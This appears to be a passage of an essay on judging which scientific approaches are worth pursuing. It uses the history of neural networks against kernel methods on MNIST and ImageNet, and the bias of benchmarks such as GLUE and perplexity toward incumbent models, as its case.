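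The rates may not continue, because researchers tend to solve the easy problems first. Five years ago the newcomer's researchers had 90 problems left, many of them presumably easy, and the incumbent's had 20, probably hard. The newcomer's researchers have since solved 22 per cent of their 90 and the incumbent's 10 per cent of their 20, which reduces the newcomer's advantage from tenfold to about twofold. If the incumbent's researchers had long ago solved all 20 of the problems that the newcomer's have just solved, the incumbent's two new solutions may also be worth more to the field. Laudan's weighting by importance allows for this, but it requires somebody to choose the weights.

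Small counts are unreliable too. After one year, the newcomer had three new solutions and the incumbent had one. If each solution were equally likely to come from either approach, the newcomer would still do at least this well 5 times in 16. For the full five years, with 20 solutions against 2, the corresponding chance is about 6 in 100,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the gap in the table, but it could easily have explained the gap after the first year, when a hasty funder might already have decided.

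The table also doesn't account for effort. If 500 people work on the incumbent and 50 on the newcomer, then the incumbent's two solutions took 2,500 person-years and the newcomer's twenty took 250. The newcomer produced a hundred times as many solutions per person-year, but if its experiments cost ten times as much in total, it may have no advantage per dollar. Funding decisions also affect the rate. When an approach loses its money, its researchers stop solving problems, which makes the decision to cut it look correct.

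Laudan's rule relies on a theory's rate of progress. A new idea has no such rate yet, which is no evidence for or against pursuing it. Fischer finds the rule hardly any help in choosing between novel theories, since it does not specify how to measure the rate or weigh the problems. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rule, focusing on the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. The rule is most useful for approaches that people have worked on for several years. A high rate over that time is a good reason to continue, and a low one despite generous funding is a reason to stop.

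### Signs of promise

Laurie Whitt argued in papers from 1990 and 1992 that past progress is the wrong basis for judging a theory's promise, especially if the theory is new. Whitt proposed looking instead for several other signs, including an analogy that directs scientists to particular problems they might solve next and a set of experimental strategies for working on those problems.

Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom shows how a theory can be promising without being credible. Nyrup recounts that Bohr did not think the model very likely to be true but hoped it would help physicists learn how electrons are arranged around the nucleus. He and others revised the model as anomalies turned up, and they regarded their ability to do so as a major success. The old quantum theory that grew from it was worth pursuing even though it got dispersion wrong for years.

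A funder who followed Whitt would ask applicants which problems their idea leads them to and how they would test their answers. An applicant with no results could win a grant. But bad ideas can also have appealing analogies, and a list of signs of promise does not settle how to weigh them.

In 2014 Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer proposed judging a theory by how coherent it might become: whether further work could make it consistent, connect its claims more closely and help it explain more. They were thinking of crises, because scientists sometimes have to replace even a well-established theory and will want an alternative at hand. A funder who agreed would keep paying for a few promising rivals while the established theory was still doing well.

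Virmajoki points out in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* (2023) that these backups would waste resources if no crisis came. In his view, a line of research is worth pursuing only in relation to some goal or possible future. A funder could apply this by listing several futures, including some that most of the field thinks far-fetched, and checking which ones current grants leave the field unprepared for. Virmajoki leaves aside how likely each future is, so the exercise would show where the gaps are but not how much to spend on filling them.

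Whether a theory is worth pursuing also depends on who is choosing. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, distinguish what an individual should pursue from what a community should. A scientist may think that somebody ought to work on the new theory and still have good reasons to stay with the established one. They also show that ranking theories one at a time can mislead a funder. Suppose theories A and B look the most promising and C somewhat less so. B would use up the whole budget, but the funder could afford A and C together. Funding A and C may be better than funding B, even though C on its own ranks below B.

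Funders usually rely on reviewers, who often disagree. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, argues from cases in sixteenth-century astronomy and twentieth-century geology and biology that many apparent disputes over which theory is better are disputes over which is worth pursuing. The scientists differ less about what each theory has achieved than about which will do best later or which questions matter most. A funder with two conflicting reviews should therefore find out whether both reviewers were judging the same thing, because an average of one reviewer's verdict on a theory's present merits and another's forecast of its future success means very little.

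In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) offer what they call the virtue-economic account, which describes an idea's benefits and drawbacks in terms of the theoretical virtues one can reasonably expect of it, such as empirical adequacy, explanatory power and coherence. Scientifically competent people weigh these virtues, usually without numbers, and must do so consistently with their judgements about other cases. For example, an assessor who thinks physicists were right to work on Bohr's model of the atom despite its known faults cannot dismiss a new theory merely because it has known faults too.

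On this account, the standards for pursuit differ from those for acceptance in more than strictness. Many philosophers deny that simplicity is evidence that a theory is true, but it can still be a good reason to investigate the theory. A funder would convene a panel, ask for reasons instead of a score, and compare the panel's verdicts with well-known past cases. Of these proposals, this is probably the closest to what good funders already do. Its weakness is that most competent judges will have trained in the incumbent paradigm, and most well-known cases are successes.

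### The expected value of pursuit

The idea of weighing costs against benefits goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who observed that hypotheses are plentiful and testing them is expensive. In its simplest form, the net value of pursuing an approach is

W = pV + I − C

where p is the chance that the approach succeeds, V is the value of success, I is the expected value of whatever else researchers learn on the way, including from failure, and C is the cost.

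Information can matter more than the chance of success. Before 2012, physicists were far from unanimous that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would find the Higgs boson, a particle their theories predicted. But according to Fischer, there was a strong consensus that ruling it out would also advance the field. In the late 1980s, other physicists looked for a "fifth force" about 1 per cent as strong as gravity, with a range of around 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded the hypothesis as refuted, yet some continued the experiments. The chance of success (p) was close to zero, but the cost (C) was small because the apparatus was already in place, and the information (I) was still worth having because the same measurements could reveal other departures from Newton's law.

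Nyrup models in more detail what researchers can expect to learn. Let h be a hypothesis about which a funder is undecided, for instance that a newcomer would beat the incumbent if it had ten times as much data. After some work, the funder will accept h, reject it or remain undecided. If remaining undecided counts as zero and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the expected gain is

G = P(h)[a·P(accept | h) − e·P(reject | h)] + P(¬h)[r·P(reject | ¬h) − e·P(accept | ¬h)]

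Here a is the value of rightly accepting h, r is the value of rightly rejecting it, and e is the loss from a mistake. ¬h means h is false, and P(accept | h) is the chance that the funder ends up accepting h if it is true.

Suppose h has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and let a = 100, r = 10 and e = 50. If h is true, the work has a 60 per cent chance of leading the funder to accept it and a 20 per cent chance of leading the funder to reject it. If h is false, the chances are 70 per cent for rejection and 5 per cent for acceptance. Then

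G = 0.1(60 − 10) + 0.9(7 − 2.5) = 5 + 4.05 = 9.05

Nearly half of the expected gain comes from the possibility that h is false. Halving the chance that h is true lowers G by only a quarter, to about 6.8. An approach that is unlikely to be right can therefore still deserve investigation, provided the investigation is likely to give a clear answer. Nyrup leaves cost out of the basic model because it is unclear whether money and knowledge can be measured in a common unit. He suggests fixing the budget and looking for the set of projects with the highest expected gain.

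These formulas are more useful for seeing what a decision depends on than for making it. Suppose a project within the incumbent approach has a 90 per cent chance of a result worth 10 units, yields 0.5 units of information and costs 5. Its W is 4.5. A newcomer project costs the same, yields 1 unit of information and would be worth 200 if it succeeded. Its W is 200p − 4, so it is the better choice if p, its chance of success, is above 4.25 per cent. Its W is 16 if p is 10 per cent and −2 if p is 1 per cent.

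Nobody can reliably tell whether a new approach has a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of success. A funder can count how often projects similar to the established approach have succeeded, but the new one has no comparable record. V is just as uncertain, since much of a new approach's value may lie in problems that nobody has posed yet. A funder can estimate the cost of the next experiment, but not the cost of bringing the approach to maturity. The information from that experiment may also be fairly predictable, but the experiment's later effects are not. Nyrup acknowledges that his models leave out how today's choices change the hypotheses, evidence and techniques available in the future.

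This leaves little more than rough estimates of what a small next step would cost and what it might reveal. So it makes sense to support new approaches in stages, starting with cheap tests that would be informative whether they succeeded or failed. This advice fails for an approach that works only with a great deal of data or computing power, because it will do badly in a cheap test however promising it is.

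### Using an acceptance score to decide pursuit

According to the pruning argument, people make the mistake of using benchmark scores to decide which theories to pursue. A benchmark score counts the problems a theory has solved so far, so it is better suited to deciding whether to accept the theory. In the example above, anyone who went by current scores would drop the newcomer, which scored 30 against 82, although it had been improving ten times as fast.

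An approach's current benchmark score is some evidence about p, and Duerr and Fischer agree that early empirical success is a legitimate reason to continue. But the score gives no information about the value of solving problems outside the benchmark, or about what researchers would learn from a failure. It is also the weakest evidence about p for the approaches that have had the least work.

Judging approaches by their present scores is still often a reasonable shortcut. A team that has to deliver a speech recogniser by spring gains nothing from an approach that will mature in ten years. Scores are also a fair guide when the candidates have had about the same amount of work. Karpathy's loop tests each edit to the same training program for five minutes, so the comparison is nearly equal and keeping the edit that scores better is usually justified.

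If a thousand ideas compete and each would take a year to investigate properly, somebody has to use a quick filter, and a benchmark score is better than a coin toss if it correlates even weakly with later success. Wrongly rejecting an idea does less harm when people keep a record of what they discarded and can easily try it again. A low score is also stronger evidence against an idea after years of serious, well-funded work than it is at the start.

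The shortcut is hardest to defend when one approach has had thirty years of refinement and the other six months. Much of the difference between their scores may then come from how much more work people have put into the older one.

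## Neural networks against kernel methods, 1989 to 2012

Neural networks returned to favour in 2012 when their benchmark scores improved, as the usual account says. The same account says they lost favour in the 1990s because support vector machines scored better, but published scores on the benchmark with the longest record mostly contradict this.

### The Bell Labs comparison

In the early 1990s, some of the best neural networks for reading handwriting came from the same group at AT&T's Bell Laboratories that invented the support vector machine. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues compared the group's programs in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995), training each on 60,000 MNIST digits and testing it on 10,000 others. Yann LeCun, who developed the networks, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, were among the authors, so both methods were probably implemented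 carefully.

The group had put MNIST together because its earlier tests had proved inadequate. Programs soon scored above 99 per cent on 1,200 digits that cooperative friends had written in boxes. A set from American envelopes had only 2,007 test digits, so an error rate of 3 per cent meant about 60 mistakes, too few for a reliable ranking. In a later government contest, the training digits came from census workers and the test digits from high-school students, and programs that had looked excellent did badly. For MNIST, the group included digits from both kinds of writer in both the training set and the test set.

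| Method | Test error | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 8.4% | 0.5 days | 0.016 MB |
| Fully connected network | 1.6% | 7 days | 0.49 MB |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 14 days | 0.068 MB |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 10 days | 11 MB |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 20 days | 0.24 MB |
| Boosted LeNet 4 | 0.7% | 35 days | 0.21 MB |

The linear classifier only adds up weighted pixels. In the fully connected network, each of 300 hidden units receives every pixel. The LeNets are convolutional networks, in which each early unit receives only a small patch of the image and units at different positions share the same weights. A stroke detector that is useful in one corner therefore works everywhere. Sharing weights also leaves fewer to learn, and LeNet 4 has about 17,000 free weights, compared with about 123,300 in the fully connected network. Boosted LeNet 4 combines three networks.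 Half of the second network's training images are ones that the first got wrong, and the third trains on images on which the first two disagree.

The standard error of an error rate p on n images is √(p(1−p)/n). For 1.1 per cent of 10,000 images, this is about 0.1 of a percentage point, or 10 mistakes. The difference between LeNet 5's 90 mistakes and the support vector machine's 110 could be due to chance, but the committee's 70 are much harder to explain that way. However, the committee and LeNet 5 had both trained on extra, artificially distorted digits. The best network trained without them had the same error rate as the support vector machine.

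LeCun and colleagues found the support vector machine's accuracy "most remarkable" because it had no built-in knowledge of images. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect its accuracy, but would hurt a convolutional network, which depends on neighbouring pixels. A fully connected network, which also ignores which pixels are neighbours, made 160 mistakes, so the support vector machine was the better general-purpose learner of the two. But it took two seconds to read a digit, against 0.03 seconds for LeNet 4, because it had to compare each new digit with about 25,000 stored ones.

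The support vector machine was a young method. Isabelle Guyon, one of its inventors, had benchmarked neural networks against older kernel methods in Paris in 1989, during her doctorate. She recalls in *Data Mining History* that everybody was working on networks when she joined Bell Labs. Vapnik, who shared her office, was promoting an algorithm he had invented in the 1960s, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. In 1991 Guyon's husband, Bernhard Boser, programmed it in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. Guyon suggested adding a kernel. Vapnik resisted at first, because the idea came from a rival team at his old institute in Russia, but Boser tried it anyway.

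Competition from kernel methods led to better neural networks. For a long time the group's best network was LeNet 1, which got 1.7 per cent of the MNIST digits wrong. After the support vector machine and other rivals beat it, the group measured how error changed with the number of training examples, concluded that it needed larger networks, and built LeNet 4 and LeNet 5. Nobody had considered LeNet 5 five years earlier, because training it would have taken months and required more data than anyone had. The paper ends with a forecast that the networks' advantage would become more striking as training sets grew.

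### The same digits after 1995

Researchers soon built some knowledge of images into support vector machines. In *Improving the accuracy and speed of support vector learning machines* (1996), Burges and Schölkopf trained a machine once, made slightly altered copies of the examples it relied on, such as a 7 moved one pixel to the left, and trained it again with these "virtual" support vectors included. This reduced the error from 1.4 to 1 per cent. A second technique replaced the stored examples with a smaller set. With both techniques, the machine ran 22 times faster than the original and had an error of 1.1 per cent.

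LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, list later results by method. The best figures to date in selected years were:

| Year | Best support vector machine | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 1998 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 2002 | 0.56% | 0.7% |
| 2003 | 0.56% | 0.4% |
| 2012 | 0.56% | 0.23% |

The table leaves out hybrids, in which a support vector machine classifies features that another program has learned. One of these reached an error rate of 0.54 per cent in 2007.

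Support vector machines were thus ahead on this benchmark for about a year, until a convolutional network from Microsoft overtook them. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt enlarged the training set with "elastic" distortions that imitate an unsteady hand. They gave every pixel a small random displacement, smoothed the displacements so that neighbouring pixels moved together, and redrew the digit. With simpler distortions, such as rotation and skewing, their network had an error of 0.6 per cent, the same as the figure they gave for the best support vector machine. Elastic distortions reduced the error to 0.4 per cent. The lead may therefore have owed as much to better training data as to the network. It also amounted to 16 images in 10,000, about one and a half standard errors if one treats the two results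 as independent.

Simard and colleagues also reported that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. The correlation was positive for "support vector machines". At the time, the best network on MNIST had an error of 0.7 per cent and the best support vector machine 0.8 per cent. The correlation does not prove prejudice against networks, since stronger researchers may already have moved to other methods, leaving weaker papers on networks, although the MNIST results gave them no reason to move.

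### Where kernel methods did lead

Digits were a favourable test for networks because they are small, simple images and there were 60,000 to learn from. Researchers sorting documents by topic usually had less favourable data. In a standard test that used Reuters news stories, some topics had only a handful of examples. *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization* (1998) compared several methods on Reuters stories and noted Thorsten Joachims's promising results with support vector machines.

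A year later, Yang and Liu (1999) ran a controlled comparison of five methods on topics of different sizes in *A Re-Examination of Text Categorization Methods*. The support vector machine did significantly better than the neural network on topics with fewer than ten positive training examples, but all five methods did about equally well on topics with more than 300. The network's deficit therefore depended on the amount of data. A nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar training documents, and a linear least-squares fit also beat the network on the rare topics, so the advantage there was not special to kernels.

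Neural networks also did poorly on photographs of objects. LeCun and others tried them on larger and more complex images, with poor results, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. One widely used benchmark, Caltech 101, had about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, or about 90 per category. With so few pictures, a network that has to learn all its features is at a disadvantage against a method that uses features designed by a human expert.

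The leading object recognition systems worked in stages. In those that used the Fisher vector, which is derived from a kernel, a program first described thousands of small patches of a picture by hand-designed measurements, such as the directions of the edges in each patch. It then recorded how these patches differed from those of a typical picture, in a list that could be hundreds of thousands of numbers long. Finally, a simple classifier, often a linear support vector machine, learned one set of weights for each category. *Compressed Fisher Vectors for Large-Scale Image Classification* reports state-of-the-art results from this approach on five datasets, one with 9 million images.

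### ImageNet, 2010 to 2012

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had made Caltech 101, released the much larger ImageNet collection in 2009. A mentor had told her that she was taking the idea too far. To interest other researchers, she set up an annual contest with about 1.4 million of its pictures in 1,000 categories. A program makes five guesses for each test picture, and counts as wrong only if none of them matches the label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the teams' best scores:

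| Year | Winning method | Winner's error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Support vector machine | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Support vector machine | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | Deep convolutional network | 16.4% | 26.2% |

Eleven teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2010. According to ImageNet's official results, one of them used a neural network, but only to shrink its list of features before passing them to a different classifier. No team entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011. Fei-Fei Li began to wonder whether her bet on a large dataset had failed.

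The 2012 winner was AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. It learned from raw pixels, with no hand-designed measurements. According to the description they gave ImageNet, the network had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights, and they trained it for about a week on two graphics processors. To stop such a large network from memorising its training pictures, they used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each training step. When they also trained on pictures from outside the contest, the error fell to 15.3 per cent.

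The test pictures changed from year to year, so comparing winners across years is slightly unfair. The Toronto team therefore also ran a version of its network on the 2010 pictures. The network's error was 17.0 per cent, against 28.2 for that year's winner and 25.7 for the best later result with Fisher vectors. Progress with the older methods had slowed by 2012, when the four best teams using them finished within three and a half percentage points of each other.

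AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, according to Understanding AI. It had eight layers, compared with seven in LeCun's 1998 network, but a thousand times as many weights. In 2013, the year after AlexNet won, the ImageNet contest attracted 24 teams, more than in its first three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, had thought of neural networks as a "dusty artifact" until she saw AlexNet's result.

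### Why researchers had given up on networks

LeCun and Hinton, who both worked on neural networks throughout this period, give different reasons for the networks' decline. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* (2017), LeCun blames an excessive respect for theory. He says the community abandoned networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. In the 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton says that networks fell short of their promise because computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small.

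Both accounts are self-serving, since neither man blames the basic idea. But they can be reconciled, because they fit different tasks. LeCun's fits digit recognition, where networks were at least as good as their rivals when reviewers lost interest in them, and Hinton's fits the recognition of photographs. Hinton's figures are roughly the right size, since ImageNet's contest had about 150 times as many pictures as Caltech 101, and AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights as LeNet 5. He also concedes that researchers started deep networks with weights that were too small, so the error signal tended to die out on its way back through the layers.

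Convenience also favoured support vector machines, which gave repeatable results without much expertise. Networks had a reputation for requiring what Simard and colleagues called "arcane black magic", a long list of tricks that beginners did not know. Simard's group set a record with a network that did without most of these tricks, and they suspected that some had been remedies for slow computers. By 2003, then, part of the reputation was out of date, but a newcomer could not have known this from the literature.

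The influence of fashion is harder to measure, but the pattern in NIPS acceptances and the haste with which researchers changed sides in 2013 are consistent with it. Hostility to neural networks was also older than support vector machines. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières describe how the symbolic school of artificial intelligence, which programmed explicit rules and symbols, had long mocked and ostracised them.

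Small datasets and ease of use were probably enough reason for most researchers to choose kernel methods. A researcher with 500 labelled documents and little time was right to use a support vector machine, and most datasets were closer to that size than to MNIST's. Respect for theory probably had more influence on which papers conferences accepted than on which methods researchers chose. Low scores were a good reason to avoid neural networks for photographs and rare text topics, but many researchers seem to have also dismissed them for tasks on which they were doing well.

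### Who kept working on them

Work on neural networks never stopped entirely. Some people had uses for them that did not depend on the approval of a machine learning conference. Bell Labs had a commercial reason to continue, since banks used LeCun's networks to read cheques, at one point more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. Microsoft wanted to recognise handwriting on tablet computers. Hinton's lecture also mentions credit-card companies that used networks to detect fraud and psychologists who used them as models of the mind.

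Hinton had a university post in Toronto. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supports small international groups of researchers, funded a programme he directed, whose members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. The sums were modest, but the programme gave scattered researchers colleagues and regular meetings. In 2009 Hinton's group got surprisingly good results in speech recognition by training a network on Nvidia graphics processors. He told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

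A third centre was IDSIA, a small Swiss institute where Jürgen Schmidhuber's group trained large networks on graphics processors before AlexNet. The group set record MNIST error rates of 0.35 per cent in 2010 and 0.23 per cent in 2012. In 2011 its network beat human test subjects in a contest to identify German traffic signs.

Schmidhuber was also one of the inventors of the long short-term memory, or LSTM, a network for sequences such as speech, which took much longer to catch on. An ordinary network for sequences, called a recurrent network, reads one item at a time and passes its internal state on to the next step. During training, the error signal has to travel back through all these steps, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, then after 100 steps the signal has shrunk to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the network cannot learn that an early word affects a late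 one. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis. He and Schmidhuber published their solution in 1997, with support from a German public research grant. They gave the network memory cells that change by addition:

c(t) = c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)

Here c(t) is the content of a cell at step t, g(t) is new information, and i(t) is a "gate" between 0 and 1 that sets how much of g(t) enters the cell. The old content carries over with a factor of exactly 1, so the signal traveling back through the cell does not shrink.

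The LSTM did very well from the start on the artificial problems its inventors chose, some of which required remembering information for 1,000 steps. Few people outside a small circle used it for the next ten years. Hidden Markov models led the established speech recognition benchmarks, and Hinton said in his lecture that backpropagation had been most disappointing for recurrent networks. In 2009 an LSTM system won contests in reading connected handwriting. By 2016 Google was using LSTMs for voice search and translation.

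The LSTM was unfinished in 1997, so this delay of well over a decade does not by itself show that reviewers misjudged it. It had no way to clear its memory until Felix Gers and colleagues added one a few years later, and it also needed faster computers and a better way of training on unsegmented speech. A few publicly funded researchers supplied much of what was missing, while the LSTM had few strong results on the benchmarks that other people cared about.

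### The theory that networks lacked

Support vector machines had two mathematical guarantees that neural networks lacked. One was that training, being a convex problem, would find the optimal solution. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the solution is optimal only for the kernel and the constant C that the designer has chosen, usually by trying several and keeping whichever predicts best. A network that stops at a suboptimal local minimum may still predict better than a support vector machine trained to the optimum with a less suitable kernel or C.

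The other assurance concerns new examples. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had shown how to limit the gap between a method's error R on new examples and its error R_train on the examples it learned from. In one common form, for yes-or-no questions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R ≤ R_train + √{[h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n}

Here n is the number of training examples and h is the VC dimension, which measures the method's flexibility as the largest number of examples it could fit whatever their labels. If a method could fit any labels, a good fit to the training data is little evidence that it will predict new examples well.

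The formula is nearly useless for a network. If we take the number of weights as a rough guess for h, LeNet 4 has h = 17,000 and n = 60,000, and the square root is 0.91 with δ = 0.05. The error on new digits should then exceed the training error by no more than 91 percentage points, while the measured test error was 1.1 per cent. For the fully connected network, which has twice as many weights as training images, the limit exceeds 100 per cent. LeCun and colleagues called it "somewhat of a mystery" that such networks worked. They guessed that training begins with small weights, which make the network behave like a much simpler one, and that its flexibility grows only as the weights do.

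There was already evidence that the formula was too pessimistic. *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1990) reported experiments in which networks learned a variety of simple functions. Their average error fell exponentially with the number of examples, n, in some cases and in proportion to 1/n in others. The theory guarantees only the 1/n rate.

Support vector machines have a more useful limit on their error, and the proof is simple. If one training example is left out and the machine is retrained on the rest, it can then be tested on the missing example. If that example was not a support vector, leaving it out changes nothing, and the machine still classifies it correctly. Only support vectors can cause mistakes in this test, so the expected error on new examples is at most about the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples.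 The Bell Labs machine stored about 25,000 images for its ten classifiers, one per digit. If each used 2,500, the limit for a single classifier is 2,500/60,000, or 4.2 per cent. That is informative, but adding up the ten limits gives 42 per cent for the whole task, far above the measured error of 1.1 per cent.

Vapnik and Larry Jackel, who led the Bell Labs group, made two bets about neural networks in 1995. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical explanation of why big networks worked on large datasets, and Vapnik bet that they would not. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. In his lecture, Hinton judges both men wrong, Jackel about the theory and Vapnik about the use. Vapnik was also a co-author of the 1995 paper that forecast a growing advantage for networks.

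Whether the later victory of networks involved a Kuhn loss depends on what one thinks the old theory explained. If it explained how a machine with a great many adjustable features can still predict well, then the victory fits the definition fairly well. Kernel researchers had an accepted explanation, the wide margin, while network researchers in 2012 had none, even though AlexNet had about 50 weights for every training picture. But nobody had to give up the theorems about kernel machines. Researchers stopped expecting a good method to come with such theorems, which is mainly the loss of a standard, and networks performed no worse on ImageNet without it.

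In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved that an extremely wide network, trained in small steps, behaves like a kernel method with kernel k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), where the gradients are with respect to the weights. Around the same time, several groups proved that gradient descent can reach zero training error in wide enough networks. These results gave neural networks something like the guaranteed optimum of kernel methods, but they apply to networks that hardly learn new features, and AlexNet was better than its rivals because it learned features.

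In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained an upper limit of about 16 per cent on the error of a randomised network on a two-class version of MNIST. The limit was loose, since the measured error was about 3 per cent, but it was no longer too high to be informative. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found in 2018 that kernel machines also predict well when they fit noisy training data perfectly. The usual explanation, that kernel machines predict well because their flexibility is limited, does not account for this. The original loss looks smaller as a result, because supporters of the old paradigm could explain less about their own methods than they believed.

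### The first three premises

The support vector machine is a counterexample to the premise that newcomers start behind. By 1995, after about four years' work in a laboratory full of network specialists, it had beaten LeNet 1 and matched LeNet 4. It built on a much older algorithm of Vapnik's, but that algorithm had received little work in the meantime. Neural networks fit the premise better when they were the neglected approach, though only on some tasks. They trailed on rare text topics and small sets of photographs, but were never far behind on digits. They never trailed on ImageNet, because the first deep network to enter the contest won it.

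The case shows that a neglected approach can overtake the dominant one by a wide margin, as the second premise requires, but not how often this happens. Historians tell the story of neural networks because the approach succeeded, and nobody has collected the histories of the methods that equally stubborn researchers pursued for 20 years without success.

In the 1995 comparison, three kinds of method that later fared very differently had the same error rate of 1.1 per cent: a convolutional network (LeNet 4, as well as two variants with a different final stage), the support vector machine, and tangent distance, a nearest-neighbour method that ignores small shifts and rotations. Convolutional networks later became the dominant method in computer vision. Support vector machines dominated much of machine learning for a decade before other methods replaced them. Nearest-neighbour methods stayed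 competitive on digits, reaching an error of 0.52 per cent in 2007, but the best team using them in the 2010 ImageNet contest had an error of 60.7 per cent.

Other measurements from the same laboratory led to a correct forecast. LeCun and colleagues based it on how error changed with the size of the training set, though confirming it took 17 years and a dataset nobody had planned. The premise therefore holds much better for single scores than for trends.

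The choice of benchmark also matters. A funder in 2000 would have kept supporting networks based on MNIST results alone, but dropped them based on results for rare news topics alone. The reviewers who turned against networks on theoretical grounds would have treated them better if they had followed the digit scores. Some historians and researchers even credit benchmarks with deep learning's eventual success.

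Hinton's lecture includes a smaller example of pruning, from before the rivalry began. He, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams worked out backpropagation in 1981, unaware that Paul Werbos had published a version in 1974. They abandoned the method because it did not work very well on the first problem they tried. Four years later Hinton tried it again, and it worked pretty well.

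## Why benchmarks favour the incumbent, and the case in their defence

Neural networks fared better on a shared benchmark of handwritten digits than they did with conference reviewers. Many researchers nevertheless blame benchmarks for holding back new approaches. They point to several sources of bias, some much easier to correct than others.

### Who chooses the tasks

A task on which every existing method scores close to zero makes a poor benchmark, because nobody can measure progress on it. Organisers therefore choose tasks that current methods can at least attempt. Koch and Peterson write that when DARPA set up its contests, it broke large problems into smaller tasks that looked attainable and measurable. As a result, there will probably be no benchmark for something that a new method does well but the incumbent cannot do at all.

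A benchmark's tasks may also suit one design. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) give the example of GLUE, a popular set of language tests. By their count, seven of its eight tasks involve comparing pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Such tasks suit the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, because it can relate every word in one sentence directly to every word in the other. They suggest that researchers might have done more with convolutional networks for language if the tasks had been different but equally sensible.

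But nobody designed GLUE around Transformers. The baseline models published with it in 2018 were recurrent networks, and the Transformer was the newcomer. The tasks gave the Transformer an advantage when it was a challenger, and again when it was the incumbent and reviewers had come to expect GLUE scores. Dehghani and colleagues found that every paper with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models used GLUE.

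### A score that suits one kind of model

Perplexity, the standard score for language models, measures how well a model predicts a text it has not seen. Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce text from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step they give every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text x, and perplexity follows from that:

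p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

perplexity = p(x)^(−1/L)

Here L is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. An autoregressive model computes the necessary probabilities as part of its normal operation.

The most common kind of diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in a few at each step, in any order, until none remain. It can produce the same text in many ways, and the probability of the text depends on all of them. Even if the model fills in one blank at a time, a text of 20 tokens has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders. Nobody can add up that many terms, so researchers usually report an upper bound on the perplexity instead of its exact value.

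Suppose a model gives a two-word text a probability of 0.08 when working from left to right and 0.02 when working from right to left. If the model picks an order at random, the true probability is the average, 0.05, and the perplexity is 0.05^(−1/2), or about 4.5. The usual bound averages the logarithms instead, which gives a probability of 0.04 and a perplexity of 5. If the model in practice always works from left to right, its perplexity is 3.5.

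Large diffusion models tend to follow a fixed rule, such as filling in the blanks they are most confident about first. In *DUEL*, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) proved that under such a rule only one order can produce a given text, so they could calculate its probability exactly by replaying the steps. On a collection of web text, an autoregressive model had a perplexity of 17.5, while a comparable diffusion model had a bound of 23.0 and an exact perplexity of 21.9. In a comparison of models of many sizes, diffusion models needed 16 times as much computing as autoregressive ones to do equally well according to the bound, and 9 times as much according to the exact figures. Some of these researchers develop diffusion models and had an interest in a more favourable score, but most of the deficit remained after their correction.

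Comparisons between other kinds of model are less certain. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) warns that the bounds of different models lie at different, unknown distances from the true values, and according to *SOL* (2026), many generative language models have no valid bound at all. A common substitute is generative perplexity, in which an autoregressive model, the incumbent kind, scores text written by the new model. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) points out that this measure is easy to game, because a model can get the best score by producing only the text that is most predictable to the scoring model.

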